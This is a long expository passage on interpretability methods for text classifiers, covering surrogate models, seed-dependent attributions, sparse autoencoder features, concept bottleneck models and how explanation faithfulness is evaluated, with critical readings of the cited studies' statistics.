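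A text may match several patterns that point to different labels, and GrASP has no rule for weighing them, so patterns alone do not explain a classifier. Shnarch and colleagues used each pattern as a yes-or-no feature in a logistic regression, and *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) does the same. In their search for sentences that make a claim about a debated topic, Shnarch and colleagues found that an average of 41.7 per cent of the top five results were correct with patterns, against 30.0 per cent with single attributes and 25.5 per cent with a convolutional network. These results come from new classifiers trained on the correct labels. To explain an existing classifier, a program could divide the texts by the labels that classifier assigns, run GrASP, fit a surrogate to the matches and measure its fidelity.

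Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used patterns to look for misleading clues in training data. Of 133 patterns for newsgroup posts about Christianity, they judged 40 irrelevant to the topic, including surnames and punctuation. They removed every training post that matched one of these 40 patterns and trained a convolutional network on the rest. Its accuracy on a separate religion dataset was 0.725, compared with 0.674 for a network trained on an equally large sample of the original posts. On the original newsgroups, the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 0.800 and 0.810 respectively. The gain on the religion dataset suggests that the ordinary network had relied on some of these clues, but the evidence is modest because results varied by 0.03 to 0.06 across five training runs.

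### Explanations that change with the random seed

Whole-text features have also attracted interest because token explanations can vary between models that perform equally well. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained CamemBERT, a French model of BERT's size, 200 times to separate opinion pieces from news. They used the same 8,000 articles each time and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the texts, the starting weights of the final layers and which neurons are temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. They selected 100 models whose accuracies, between 95.0 and 95.7 per cent, did not differ significantly.

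For two short passages, Bogaert and colleagues computed token attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared them across the 100 models. The correlations were 0.13 for one passage and 0.38 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. On a third text, the explanations for two models emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for another model with the same prediction emphasised political actors such as "gouvernement". The correlations come from only two passages and one attribution method, which Bogaert and colleagues note may be unfaithful, so the models may differ less than their explanations do.

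They contrast these models with a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, including the rates of adjectives, numbers, negations and first-person pronouns. Training the regression always produces the same solution, so its explanations don't depend on the random seed. It was 88.9 per cent accurate on articles from the original broadcaster, RTBF, and 76.8 per cent on articles from the newspaper *Le Soir*.

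To improve it, Bogaert and colleagues looked for words that CamemBERT's explanations emphasised consistently. From ten of the models, they kept the words that ranked in the top 100 for at least five. Among the top 50 words for each class, they noticed recurring types, such as verbs of quotation and days of the week for news, and discourse markers such as "bref" ("in short") for opinion. They turned these observations into nine new features, including average concreteness. Accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent on RTBF and 80.6 per cent on *Le Soir*, but only the gain on *Le Soir* was significant.

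The *Le Soir* result is the better test, because accuracy on RTBF was measured on the same articles whose explanations supplied the word lists. Its statistical significance is less secure than it looks, because the paper's formula for comparing two accuracies omits a factor of two in the variance. Correcting this lowers the test statistic from about 2.9 to 2.1, just above the threshold of 1.96.

The improved regression learned from the correct labels and is not a surrogate for CamemBERT, so its stable explanations describe only its own decisions. CamemBERT's best accuracy on *Le Soir* was 90.5 per cent, so the two classifiers must disagree on a fair number of articles. Fitting a regression on the same features to the outputs of each of the 100 CamemBERT models would show whether the models rely on the same features even though their token attributions differ.

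### Replacing LIWC categories with substitutes

Named features invite the assumption that the names explain any improvement they bring. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested this assumption in July 2026 on five English and Chinese collections of interviews and recordings, with 52 to 275 participants each. Simple classifiers had to predict whether a participant was labelled as depressed. They received vectors that neural networks had computed from the participant's speech and, in one of two setups, the transcript. Yeh and colleagues then added the LIWC rates or one of three substitutes:

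- **Rotated rates** mix the categories mathematically, so that no column corresponds to a named category but nearly all the information remains.
- **Shuffled rates** give each participant the real LIWC profile of someone else.
- **Random rates** draw every category separately, so that each has a realistic range but the profile belongs to nobody.

The table shows how much higher the F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was with the real LIWC rates than with each alternative:

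| Alternative to the real LIWC rates | Speech and transcript vectors | WhiSPA speech vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.002 | −0.008 |
| Rotated rates | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| Shuffled rates | 0.008 | −0.001 |
| Random rates | 0.006 | −0.003 |

None of the eight differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest, 0.024, arose because the rotated rates did more harm than the real ones, not because the named categories helped. With those speech vectors, the real rates did 0.008 worse than adding nothing, so the rotated rates must have done 0.032 worse.

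The study could easily have missed a small effect because it treated the five collections as five observations, for which the lowest possible p-value in this test is 2/32, or 0.0625. Replacing the transcript vectors with shuffled ones had a larger effect, at 0.082, but that was not significant after correction either. Yeh and colleagues conclude that evidence for a stable gain is limited, not that LIWC contains no information about depression. They still consider its categories useful for describing how people in each collection speak.

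This experiment tested features added to a classifier, but the rotation has a direct lesson for surrogates. Let $s$ be a text's list of feature values, $\beta$ the coefficients of a linear surrogate, and $R$ any rotation, so that $R^\top R = I$. Then

$$(R\beta)^\top (Rs) = \beta^\top R^\top R\, s = \beta^\top s$$

A linear surrogate fitted without a penalty has exactly the same fidelity with rotated features as with named ones, although its coefficients may be completely different. Fidelity measures how much information the features contain together, so it can't confirm that the classifier uses the named categories.

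### Correlated features and controlled rewriting

Even a surrogate with high fidelity may rely on a feature that the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier only counts negative words, and longer reviews in a collection tend to contain more of them. If the correlation between length and the number of negative words is 0.9, a linear surrogate that uses only length has an $R^2$ of 0.9², or 0.81, which equals the lowest value for Hemenway and Wolfe's random forests. Testing on new reviews from the same source won't reveal the mistake, because length and negative words are correlated there too. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore describe their importances as evidence about the surrogate, not as a view of DeBERTa's internal process, and say that the relevance of this evidence to DeBERTa depends on fidelity.

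To find out whether the classifier responds to a feature, someone has to change that feature and keep the others as constant as possible. In eli5's artificial example, adding one space to a text without "medication" would flip the label every time. Most features need more careful rewriting:

1. Choose a feature that the surrogate ranks highly, and rewrite a sample of texts to raise or lower it without changing their meaning.
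2. Rewrite the same texts a second time, changing about as many words but leaving the feature where it was. These versions show the effect of rewriting as such.
3. Recompute all the features, since a rewrite may have changed others by accident.
4. Compare the classifier's average score for the two sets of rewrites.
5. Compute the difference that the surrogate predicts for the same rewrites.

If the surrogate predicts a change of 0.3 and the classifier's score hardly changes, the feature was probably a proxy for something else. For the essays, a program could insert agreement errors without altering sentence structure. A large fall in the Conventions score would show that DeBERTa detects errors that the 61 features mostly miss. Hemenway and Wolfe's method has no such step, and the eli5 tutorial covers only deletion. Removing six highlighted words from the kidney-stone post lowers a real classifier's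 probability for "medicine" from 0.995 to 0.376. This confirms that the words matter together, but deleting them also shortens the text.

A matching change in the classifier's score leaves some doubt about its cause. The example review can become "The film is not bad. But the ending is unwatchable." All ten words remain, but the shorter sentences raise its Flesch score from 78 to 83. If the classifier's score changes, it may be responding to readability or to the extra full stop. Replacing long words with short synonyms also raises the Flesch score but leaves the punctuation alone. A classifier that tracked readability should respond to both edits, whereas one that counted full stops would respond only to the first.

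## Units taken from inside the classifier

A Transformer receives subword tokens, but each layer updates every token's vector using information from other tokens. Deeper layers may therefore compute with units other than the tokenizer's. Apart from T-EBAnO's clusters of word vectors, all the units described so far came from the text or an outside tool, and they need not match anything in those layers. Researchers have looked inside language models for whole words, and also for a much larger set of units that are not tied to particular spans of text.

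### Split words inside language models

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models put split words back together. The researchers took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonsense words by shuffling the tokens while keeping endings at the end. At each layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier compared the last token's vector with the four nearest labelled examples to tell words from nonsense. Its accuracy peaked at 89 per cent, at layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61 per cent when the classifier used the second-to-last token, so the signal appears mainly once the word is complete.

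They then tried to read the word from its last token. They split words that normally form one token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts") and found the entry in the model's vocabulary closest to the last token's vector. By layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. For words with typing errors, the figure was about 40 per cent. Words outside the vocabulary have no such entry, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64 per cent of the time. For 22.6 per cent of these words, no layer's vector got the model to write the word.

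A readable word might still have no effect on the model's answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by splitting each country's name into two tokens and giving the model the prompt "The capital of [country] is". The model answered 88 per cent of these prompts correctly. They cancelled the output of a few feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately. Cancelling random outputs cut accuracy to 74 per cent, while cancelling those that carried the country's full name cut it to 41 per cent. This is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the assembled word.

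Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a related effect that extends to multi-word names. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to identify a token or its neighbours from one token's vector. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a word split into several tokens or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole.

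They turned this into a score for finding the model's own units. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token $i$ places from token $t$. A sequence of $n$ tokens from $p$ to $q$ scores

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big[\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big]$$

where $s$ is +1 if token $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before it. A program then cuts each document into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it found about 1,800 recurring sequences for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 44.9 per cent of them were split words or names. But it found less than 2 per cent of the split words and names in the articles. For Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, only 5 per cent of the sequences were split words or names. Feucht and colleagues point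 out that this model's larger vocabulary favours longer expressions, but its top sequence in one article was ". After the Games she commented", which is hard to see as a unit of meaning.

The score also measures more than erasure. For a three-token sequence, only four of the seven terms in the score concern tokens inside the sequence, so complete erasure can contribute at most 4/7, or 0.57. The highest-scoring sequence for Llama 2 in another collection, "lower case", has three tokens and scores 0.74. At least 0.17 of that must come from earlier tokens that became easier to recover. The drop in probe accuracy is therefore better established than the list of units derived from it.

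Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, later located the assembly of word pieces more precisely by copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones carried a word's identity. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, attention passes information from the earlier pieces to the last one at layer 1, and the feedforward part combines it with the last piece. They found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, spread over one to ten layers depending on how the model encodes position. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the full word.

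These findings strengthen the case for using words rather than subwords as the default unit, and for treating a name like "Star Wars" as one unit. They come mostly from models that process text from left to right, which can't represent a complete word before its last token. BERT processes text in both directions and may store words differently. Combining subwords into words inside the model also affects methods that compute attributions from the vectors of a middle layer. Most of the attribution for "unwatchable" could fall on its last piece, and averaging over the pieces would then make the word's score too low.

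### Sparse autoencoders

A classifier's vectors contain more than whole words, presumably including properties such as praise or complaint in a sentiment classifier. Individual neurons are poor units for representing these properties because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have entries, so concepts must share entries.

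A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}\rVert_1$$

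Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ usually sets negative values to zero. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activation.

Suppose a dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total activation of 2.8. It could also use 2 of the third direction alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the second, which has a single active feature.

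Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology:

1. Run articles through the classifier and record each token's vector, which has 768 entries, at a chosen layer.
2. Train an autoencoder with 6,144 features to reconstruct these vectors, allowing only eight active features per token.
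3. Run articles through both networks and record which tokens activate each feature.
4. Read the snippets with the highest activations and decide what they have in common.
5. Compare the predicted and true labels of the articles that activate the feature.

Step 4 produced names such as sports statistics, hostages and Nintendo consoles. The names tend to fit a feature's highest activations better than its weaker ones. One feature's top snippets all concerned the Space Shuttle, but it also responded, more weakly, to "shuttled" in a story about neglect and to "like something from the uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take the latter for the aircraft carrier, but the fictional starship seems at least as likely, given the wording and a snippet about Star Trek fans in the same list. With only a few words of context, even the people naming a feature can be unsure what it responded to.

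Step 5 helps find features that accompany mistakes, such as labelling technology articles as business. Kerrigan and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. A feature may be common in misclassified articles without affecting the label.

### From features to a class score

To measure a feature's effect, a program can switch it off inside the network. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the vector that the classifier uses for its decision, $z_j$ the activation of feature $j$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ its direction and $\mathbf{b}$ the decoder's constant term. The on/off vector now records which features are present, and the map returns an internal vector instead of a text:

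$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Setting $z_j$ to zero and running the remaining layers shows how the prediction changes without the feature. This removes no words, so it doesn't create ungrammatical text, but the altered vector may still be unlike any that a real text produces.

If only a linear layer with weights $\mathbf{w}$ follows, the attributions need no sampling:

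$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \sum_j z_j(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j) + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}})$$

The last term is the part of the score that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. Suppose the film review activates a "mild approval" feature at 2, with a weight of +0.3, and a "strong complaint" feature at 3, with a weight of −0.5. These features contribute +0.6 and −1.5. If the constant term is zero and the unreconstructed part is −0.1, the score is −1.0. If a single feature responds to the combined meaning of "not" and "bad", no one has to divide their interaction between the two words.

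In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduced ClassifSAE, an autoencoder designed to extract features from inside a text classifier. It works on one vector per text, which for BERT is the start marker's vector. They trained it together with a small classifier that must reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the features, which pushes the relevant information into that subset. A further penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than a tenth of the texts.

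They compared 20 features, or concepts, from each of five methods on four classification datasets and seven models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table gives averages over the datasets for the smallest and largest models. "Labels changed" is the share of texts, among those containing a concept, that get a different label when the program removes that concept. Coherence is a standardised measure of the similarity in meaning between texts that activate the same concept, based on a separate language model.

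| Method | BERT, labels changed | BERT, coherence | Llama, labels changed | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 0.01 | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

On BERT, HI-Concept had the most influence on labels and ClassifSAE was the most coherent. HI-Concept's lead is partly due to its training, which includes a stand-in for the influence measure. ClassifSAE has an advantage in coherence because its concepts were active in fewer texts (about 10 per cent on BERT, compared with 39 per cent for HI-Concept), and a small group of texts is more likely to share a topic than a large one. On Llama, ConceptSHAP's average coherence is slightly higher than ClassifSAE's, although Le Bail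 and colleagues report that ClassifSAE was the most coherent throughout.

Replacing BERT's vector with ClassifSAE's reconstruction preserved the label for 97.7 per cent of texts. The 20 concepts together therefore hold nearly all the information that determines the label, yet removing one seldom changes it. Removing concepts one at a time can miss evidence that several of them share, just as removing sentences one at a time can miss an opinion repeated in several sentences.

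Features can also serve as inputs to a new classifier. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) trains a logistic regression on features from Gemma 2, a Google language model. The regression's coefficients explain only that regression, not any classifier already in use.

### Atomic interpretable units

A faithful attribution to a feature is of little use if nobody can tell what the feature means. Zhang and Wang (2026) start from this point in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which presents a framework for judging units. They argue that attributions can correctly reflect a model's computation and still be uninterpretable because they are attached to the wrong units. For example, in the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal, a high attribution for the word "Socrates" could mean that the model responded to a person's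 name, the subject of a premise or a capital letter.

The framework distinguishes the concepts that an explanation should cover from the units that receive attributions. An atomic unit is one to which a method assigns an attribution directly, without breaking it down further. Zhang and Wang derive five requirements for a set of such units:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two units stand for the same concept |
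| Completeness | Every concept has a unit |
| Monosemanticity | No unit mixes unrelated concepts |
| No dead units | Every unit is active on some input |
| Per-input sparsity | Only a few units are active on any one input |

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so only indirect tests are possible. The requirements also don't specify how finely to divide concepts. "Complaint" may be one concept to someone sorting reviews and ten to someone studying film criticism. Zhang and Wang accept that monosemanticity can be judged only at a stated level of detail.

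Their tests give special attention to the features that account for most of the activation. The dominance of feature $i$ on input $x$ is its share of the total:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

To test whether a feature mixes meanings, a language model first writes a description of the feature from examples that activate it strongly. Then a language model uses only that description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the feature. The examples come from its low, middle and high activations, one from each. The score, called DAME, is the share of questions with all three in the right order. Guessing would give 17 per cent.

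Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders. Descriptions of the quarter of features with the highest average dominance put three examples in the correct order in 61.8 per cent of questions, compared with 64.1 per cent for the other features. The difference is statistically clear (p < 0.000001) but small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder showed no significant deficit. For anyone planning to use these features as units, the overall level matters more, because the descriptions failed on more than a third of the questions for both groups.

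Zhang and Wang counted two features as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeded 0.7. In the median autoencoder, features in the dominant quarter averaged 1.64 times as many duplicates as the average active feature. Some duplicates are hard to notice because they are rarely active together. In an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either direction to the model's vectors had nearly the same effect, raising the score of the word "aim" by an average of 0.56 and 0.61 respectively.

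Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In a classifier, it could split a complaint feature into one for complaints about actors and another for complaints about plots. Each explanation would look reasonable by itself, but a ranking of features over many reviews would divide the influence of complaints between two entries and place both too low. These tests used general language models, so it is not yet known how common the problem is in classifiers.

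*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines atoms without reference to human concepts. Atoms must be nearly at right angles to one another under a suitable measure, and a few active at a time must be enough to reconstruct the model's vectors accurately. Neurons reconstruct the vectors perfectly but have a stability of only 0.5 per cent. Widely used autoencoder features reach 68.2 per cent stability but explain only 48.8 per cent of the variance. Hu and colleagues trained larger autoencoders that exceeded 99 per cent on both stability and variance explained in three models. This answers the complaint that features leave out much of the computation. They also report that their atoms are less likely to mix meanings, but this doesn't show that a reader could name them.

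### Testing a feature's name

People usually check a feature's name by looking at the examples that activate it most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why this isn't enough. Suppose a unit responds to pictures of dogs and cats, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every picture that activates the unit fits both "pet" and "animal", so both names get a perfect score. Intersection over union also counts the animals that don't activate the unit. It gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

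Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half the labels for a correct concept or by adding extra ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Ranking three examples, as DAME does, can also miss an overly broad name. If the low-activation example shows a car, the name "animal" works as well as "pet" for ranking it.

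Anyone who calls a feature "strong complaint" should look for complaints that don't activate it and for other texts that do. Even if the name passes that test, the feature's effect on the predicted label must be measured separately.

### Concepts trained into a model

A developer can avoid naming features afterwards by choosing the concepts before training. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts. Its training data must be annotated with both the concepts and the label. Since few datasets have concept annotations, recent text classifiers often rely on language models to supply them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes versions in which a language model also proposes the concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech and replies that counter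 it. Unlike the adjective groups from a tagger, these adjectives describe the whole text and need not occur in it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label passages with them. A concept module sits between the Transformer and its output layer. The module adds its parts together, so each output score is exactly the sum of contributions from named concepts and from an unnamed part. In the developers' own results, the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

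The exact sum removes one source of doubt, because the explanation uses no surrogate or sampling. The concept names are still only as reliable as the annotator that supplied the labels, and a variable trained to predict "complaint" may also carry other information that accompanies complaints. An explanation can also add up exactly while leaving most of the score in the part without names.

### Finding the words behind a feature

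A reader can't tell from a feature or concept variable where to look in the text, as they can with T-EBAnO's clusters of visible words. A display can mark the token at which a feature is active, but that token's vector also contains information from its context. When users of Kerrigan and colleagues' tool copied a highlighted snippet into its test box, the feature's activation didn't always match its original value, because words outside the snippet had contributed to that value. ClassifSAE's features describe the whole text, so a display has no such token to mark.

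A program can trace a feature back to the text by deleting words and recording the change in the feature's activation instead of the label's score. In the film review, deleting "unwatchable" might reduce "strong complaint" from 3 to 0.2. Such deletions should be less disruptive for Steerling because it learned from text with masked tokens. But someone must again decide whether to delete tokens, words or phrases, and if "mild approval" depended on "not" and "bad" together, the problem of interactions between words would arise again.

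## Testing whether an explanation tracks the classifier when units differ in size

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how much text a test removes. Removing the top three sentences deletes far more text than removing the top three words, which can make a sentence-level explanation look more faithful. Suppose a 200-word review has ten 20-word sentences, each containing two opinion words. The classifier adds 0.1 to its score for each opinion word and ignores all other words, so the full review scores 2.0.

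| Removal | Words removed | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Top three words | 3 | 0.3 |
| Three random words | 3 | 0.03 on average |
| Top three sentences | 60 | 0.6 |
| Three random sentences | 60 | 0.6 |
| Top 60 words | 60 | 2.0 |

The sentence explanation appears twice as faithful as the word explanation when we remove the top three units from each, even though its ranking is uninformative. All ten sentences matter equally, so removing three random ones lowers the score just as much. Removing the top three words lowers the score ten times as much as removing three random words. If we instead remove 60 words for each explanation, removing the top 60 words takes out all 20 opinion words, and the score falls to zero.

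One remedy is to remove the same percentage of the text for every explanation. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some attention layers pruned, removes or keeps the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of tokens and averages the results. This works less well for large units. In a text of five equal sentences, 10 per cent is half a sentence, so a sentence-level test has to skip that step or remove a whole sentence, which is 20 per cent of the text.

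Matching the amount of text also gives small units an advantage. Any three 20-word sentences are a set of 60 words, so the best 60 words can never have worse comprehensiveness or sufficiency than the best three sentences. In practice, attribution methods don't find the best set, so larger units can still score better, even though there are fewer sets of them to choose from. A comparison therefore also needs a random control for each kind of unit, such as random sentences for a sentence explanation.

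### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, matched the number of tokens and included random controls. They used two datasets, SNLI and FEVER, in which a classifier reads two texts and chooses among three labels. SNLI tests natural language inference, and FEVER pairs claims with evidence that may support or contradict them. The classifiers were two Transformers, BERT-base and BART-base.

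They compared single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, and pairs of spans that the Louvain algorithm had built from the token pairs. Each kind of explanation came in three versions, based on Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. Two datasets, two classifiers and three versions make 12 cases. They matched the explanations as follows:

1. Take the top span pairs for a text and count the distinct tokens in them.
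2. Take as many top-ranked single tokens as are needed to reach that number.
3. Do the same with the top-ranked token pairs.
4. For comprehensiveness, replace the selected tokens with the mask token. For sufficiency, mask everything else.
5. Record whether the label changes.

If the top span pair is "fast asleep" and "wide awake", for example, the token explanation can use its top four tokens. Counting label changes is cruder than measuring probabilities.

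The first two rows of the table show the number of cases in which each kind of explanation scored best, and the other rows show the published scores averaged over the 12 cases.

| Property | Tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, cases won | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, cases won | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human annotations, % | 64.9 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Simulatability, gain in F1 points | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
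| Complexity, entropy (lower is simpler) | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.23 |

Span pairs never had the best comprehensiveness in the 12 cases. If the cases were independent and all three kinds were equally likely to come out best, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues explain that spans include context words that contribute little to the prediction, which is the disadvantage larger units face under matched budgets. Tokens came out best in seven cases and token pairs in five, a difference too small to mean much.

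The sufficiency result is more surprising, because the token explanation could have included the same words as the spans. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the spans' coherence. But if the three kinds of explanation were equally likely to win each case, one of them would still win at least seven of 12 independent cases about 20 per cent of the time. On FEVER, the span pairs also struggled to beat random span pairs. The spans' advantage may therefore come partly from giving the classifier unbroken runs of text, whether or not it relied on those runs for its original prediction.

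The paper also defines sufficiency inconsistently. Its formula gives a higher score when the label stays the same, but according to the chart captions, lower scores are better. An appendix describes the score as an average of prediction changes, which agrees with the captions and suggests that the formula is reversed. If the charts do follow the formula, the sufficiency ranking would need to be reversed.

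Agreement with human annotations measures how highly an explanation ranks the tokens that people marked. The random controls scored almost as well as the explanations, averaging 71.0 for span pairs and 71.1 for token pairs. Single-token explanations did worse than their control, which averaged 68.4, and beat it in only two of 12 cases. For FEVER, the correct tokens came from pairs that annotators had marked, which probably favoured explanations that use pairs.

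A stricter comparison required explanations to match whole pairs rather than individual tokens. Span pairs beat token pairs in all 12 cases, for example by 57.4 to 37.0 with BERT's attention weights on SNLI. However, random span pairs also beat random token pairs on both datasets and both classifiers. After subtracting the scores of the corresponding random pairs, span pairs led in six cases and token pairs in the other six. The evidence that the Louvain algorithm finds more plausible pairs is therefore weak.

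To measure simulatability, Sun and colleagues trained a second model of the same type as the classifier to predict the classifier's labels. They marked the explanation in the text with angle brackets and rank numbers, and compared the second model's F1 score with that of a model trained without explanations. Span pairs helped most in ten of 12 cases according to the published scores (nine according to the paper's text), with gains of 1.8 to 7.9 points. When the explanation was instead listed after the text, span pairs helped most in eight cases, and their average gain was 4.2 points, compared with 2.9 for tokens and 2.2 for token pairs.

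This is the strongest result for span pairs, but the simulator was a model, not a person. Sun and colleagues ran no human test, though they cite earlier work in which automated simulatability correlated with human results. The simulator's input also included explanations of the predictions it was tested on. Sun and colleagues argue that highlights add no information to the text, but the choice of highlighted words can depend on the predicted label and so reveal it.

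Complexity is the entropy of the attributions, which is low when a few units have most of the total:

$$-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

Three units with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, while three units with equal shares have an entropy of 1.10. An explanation with lower entropy isn't necessarily easier to understand, because the measure counts a long span pair as one unit, the same as a single token. It also penalises an accurate explanation of a text in which several units matter equally.

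Both tasks compare two texts, so span pairs have an obvious use that they lack in a film review. The study provides no direct evidence about classifiers that read one text. Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study verbatim, so it isn't a second confirmation.

### When faithfulness measures disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even when two units have the same length. Suppose A and B are units of equal size in a longer review, and a classifier gives these invented probabilities for the negative label:

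| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.9 |
| A alone | 0.8 |
| B alone | 0.5 |
| Review without A | 0.8 |
| Review without B | 0.4 |

A has the better sufficiency score (0.1 against 0.4 for B, where lower is better), but B has the better comprehensiveness score (0.5 against 0.1 for A, where higher is better). A is nearly enough to produce the label by itself, yet removing it from the review has little effect. Removing B has a larger effect, although B alone isn't enough to produce the label.

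Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. They argue that "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs can test that claim, and how to combine the results. Anyone using the measures has to justify these choices for their purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier can do without a phrase needs comprehensiveness, while sufficiency suits someone checking whether a short extract supports the label.

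Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. When the alterations are removals, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\left(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i - \big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)\big]\right)^2\right]$$

where $R$ is a randomly chosen set of units. Lower is better. This measure can compare units of different sizes on the same removals. Token attributions can predict the effect of removing a sentence by addition, but a sentence attribution can't predict the effect of removing one word. A test that removes whole sentences is therefore one that both explanations can take.

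In the earlier example, the score is 1 only if three words are all present, and a phrase contains two of them. Removing the phrase, the remaining word or both lowers the score by 1. Summed token values predict drops of ⅔, ⅓ and 1, while values computed with the phrase as one unit predict ½, ½ and 1. With equal weight on the three removals, infidelity is 0.185 for the summed token values and 0.167 for the values computed with the phrase as one unit, so treating the phrase as a unit does slightly better.

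### Planted shortcuts

Another approach is to train a classifier to rely on known words and check whether an explanation finds them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and an LSTM on short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments labelled toxic or not. Their procedure was:

1. Choose a rule and invent marker words that do not occur in the dataset.
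2. Copy some of the texts, insert the markers at random positions and set the labels by the rule. The copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts whose labels depend only on the markers.
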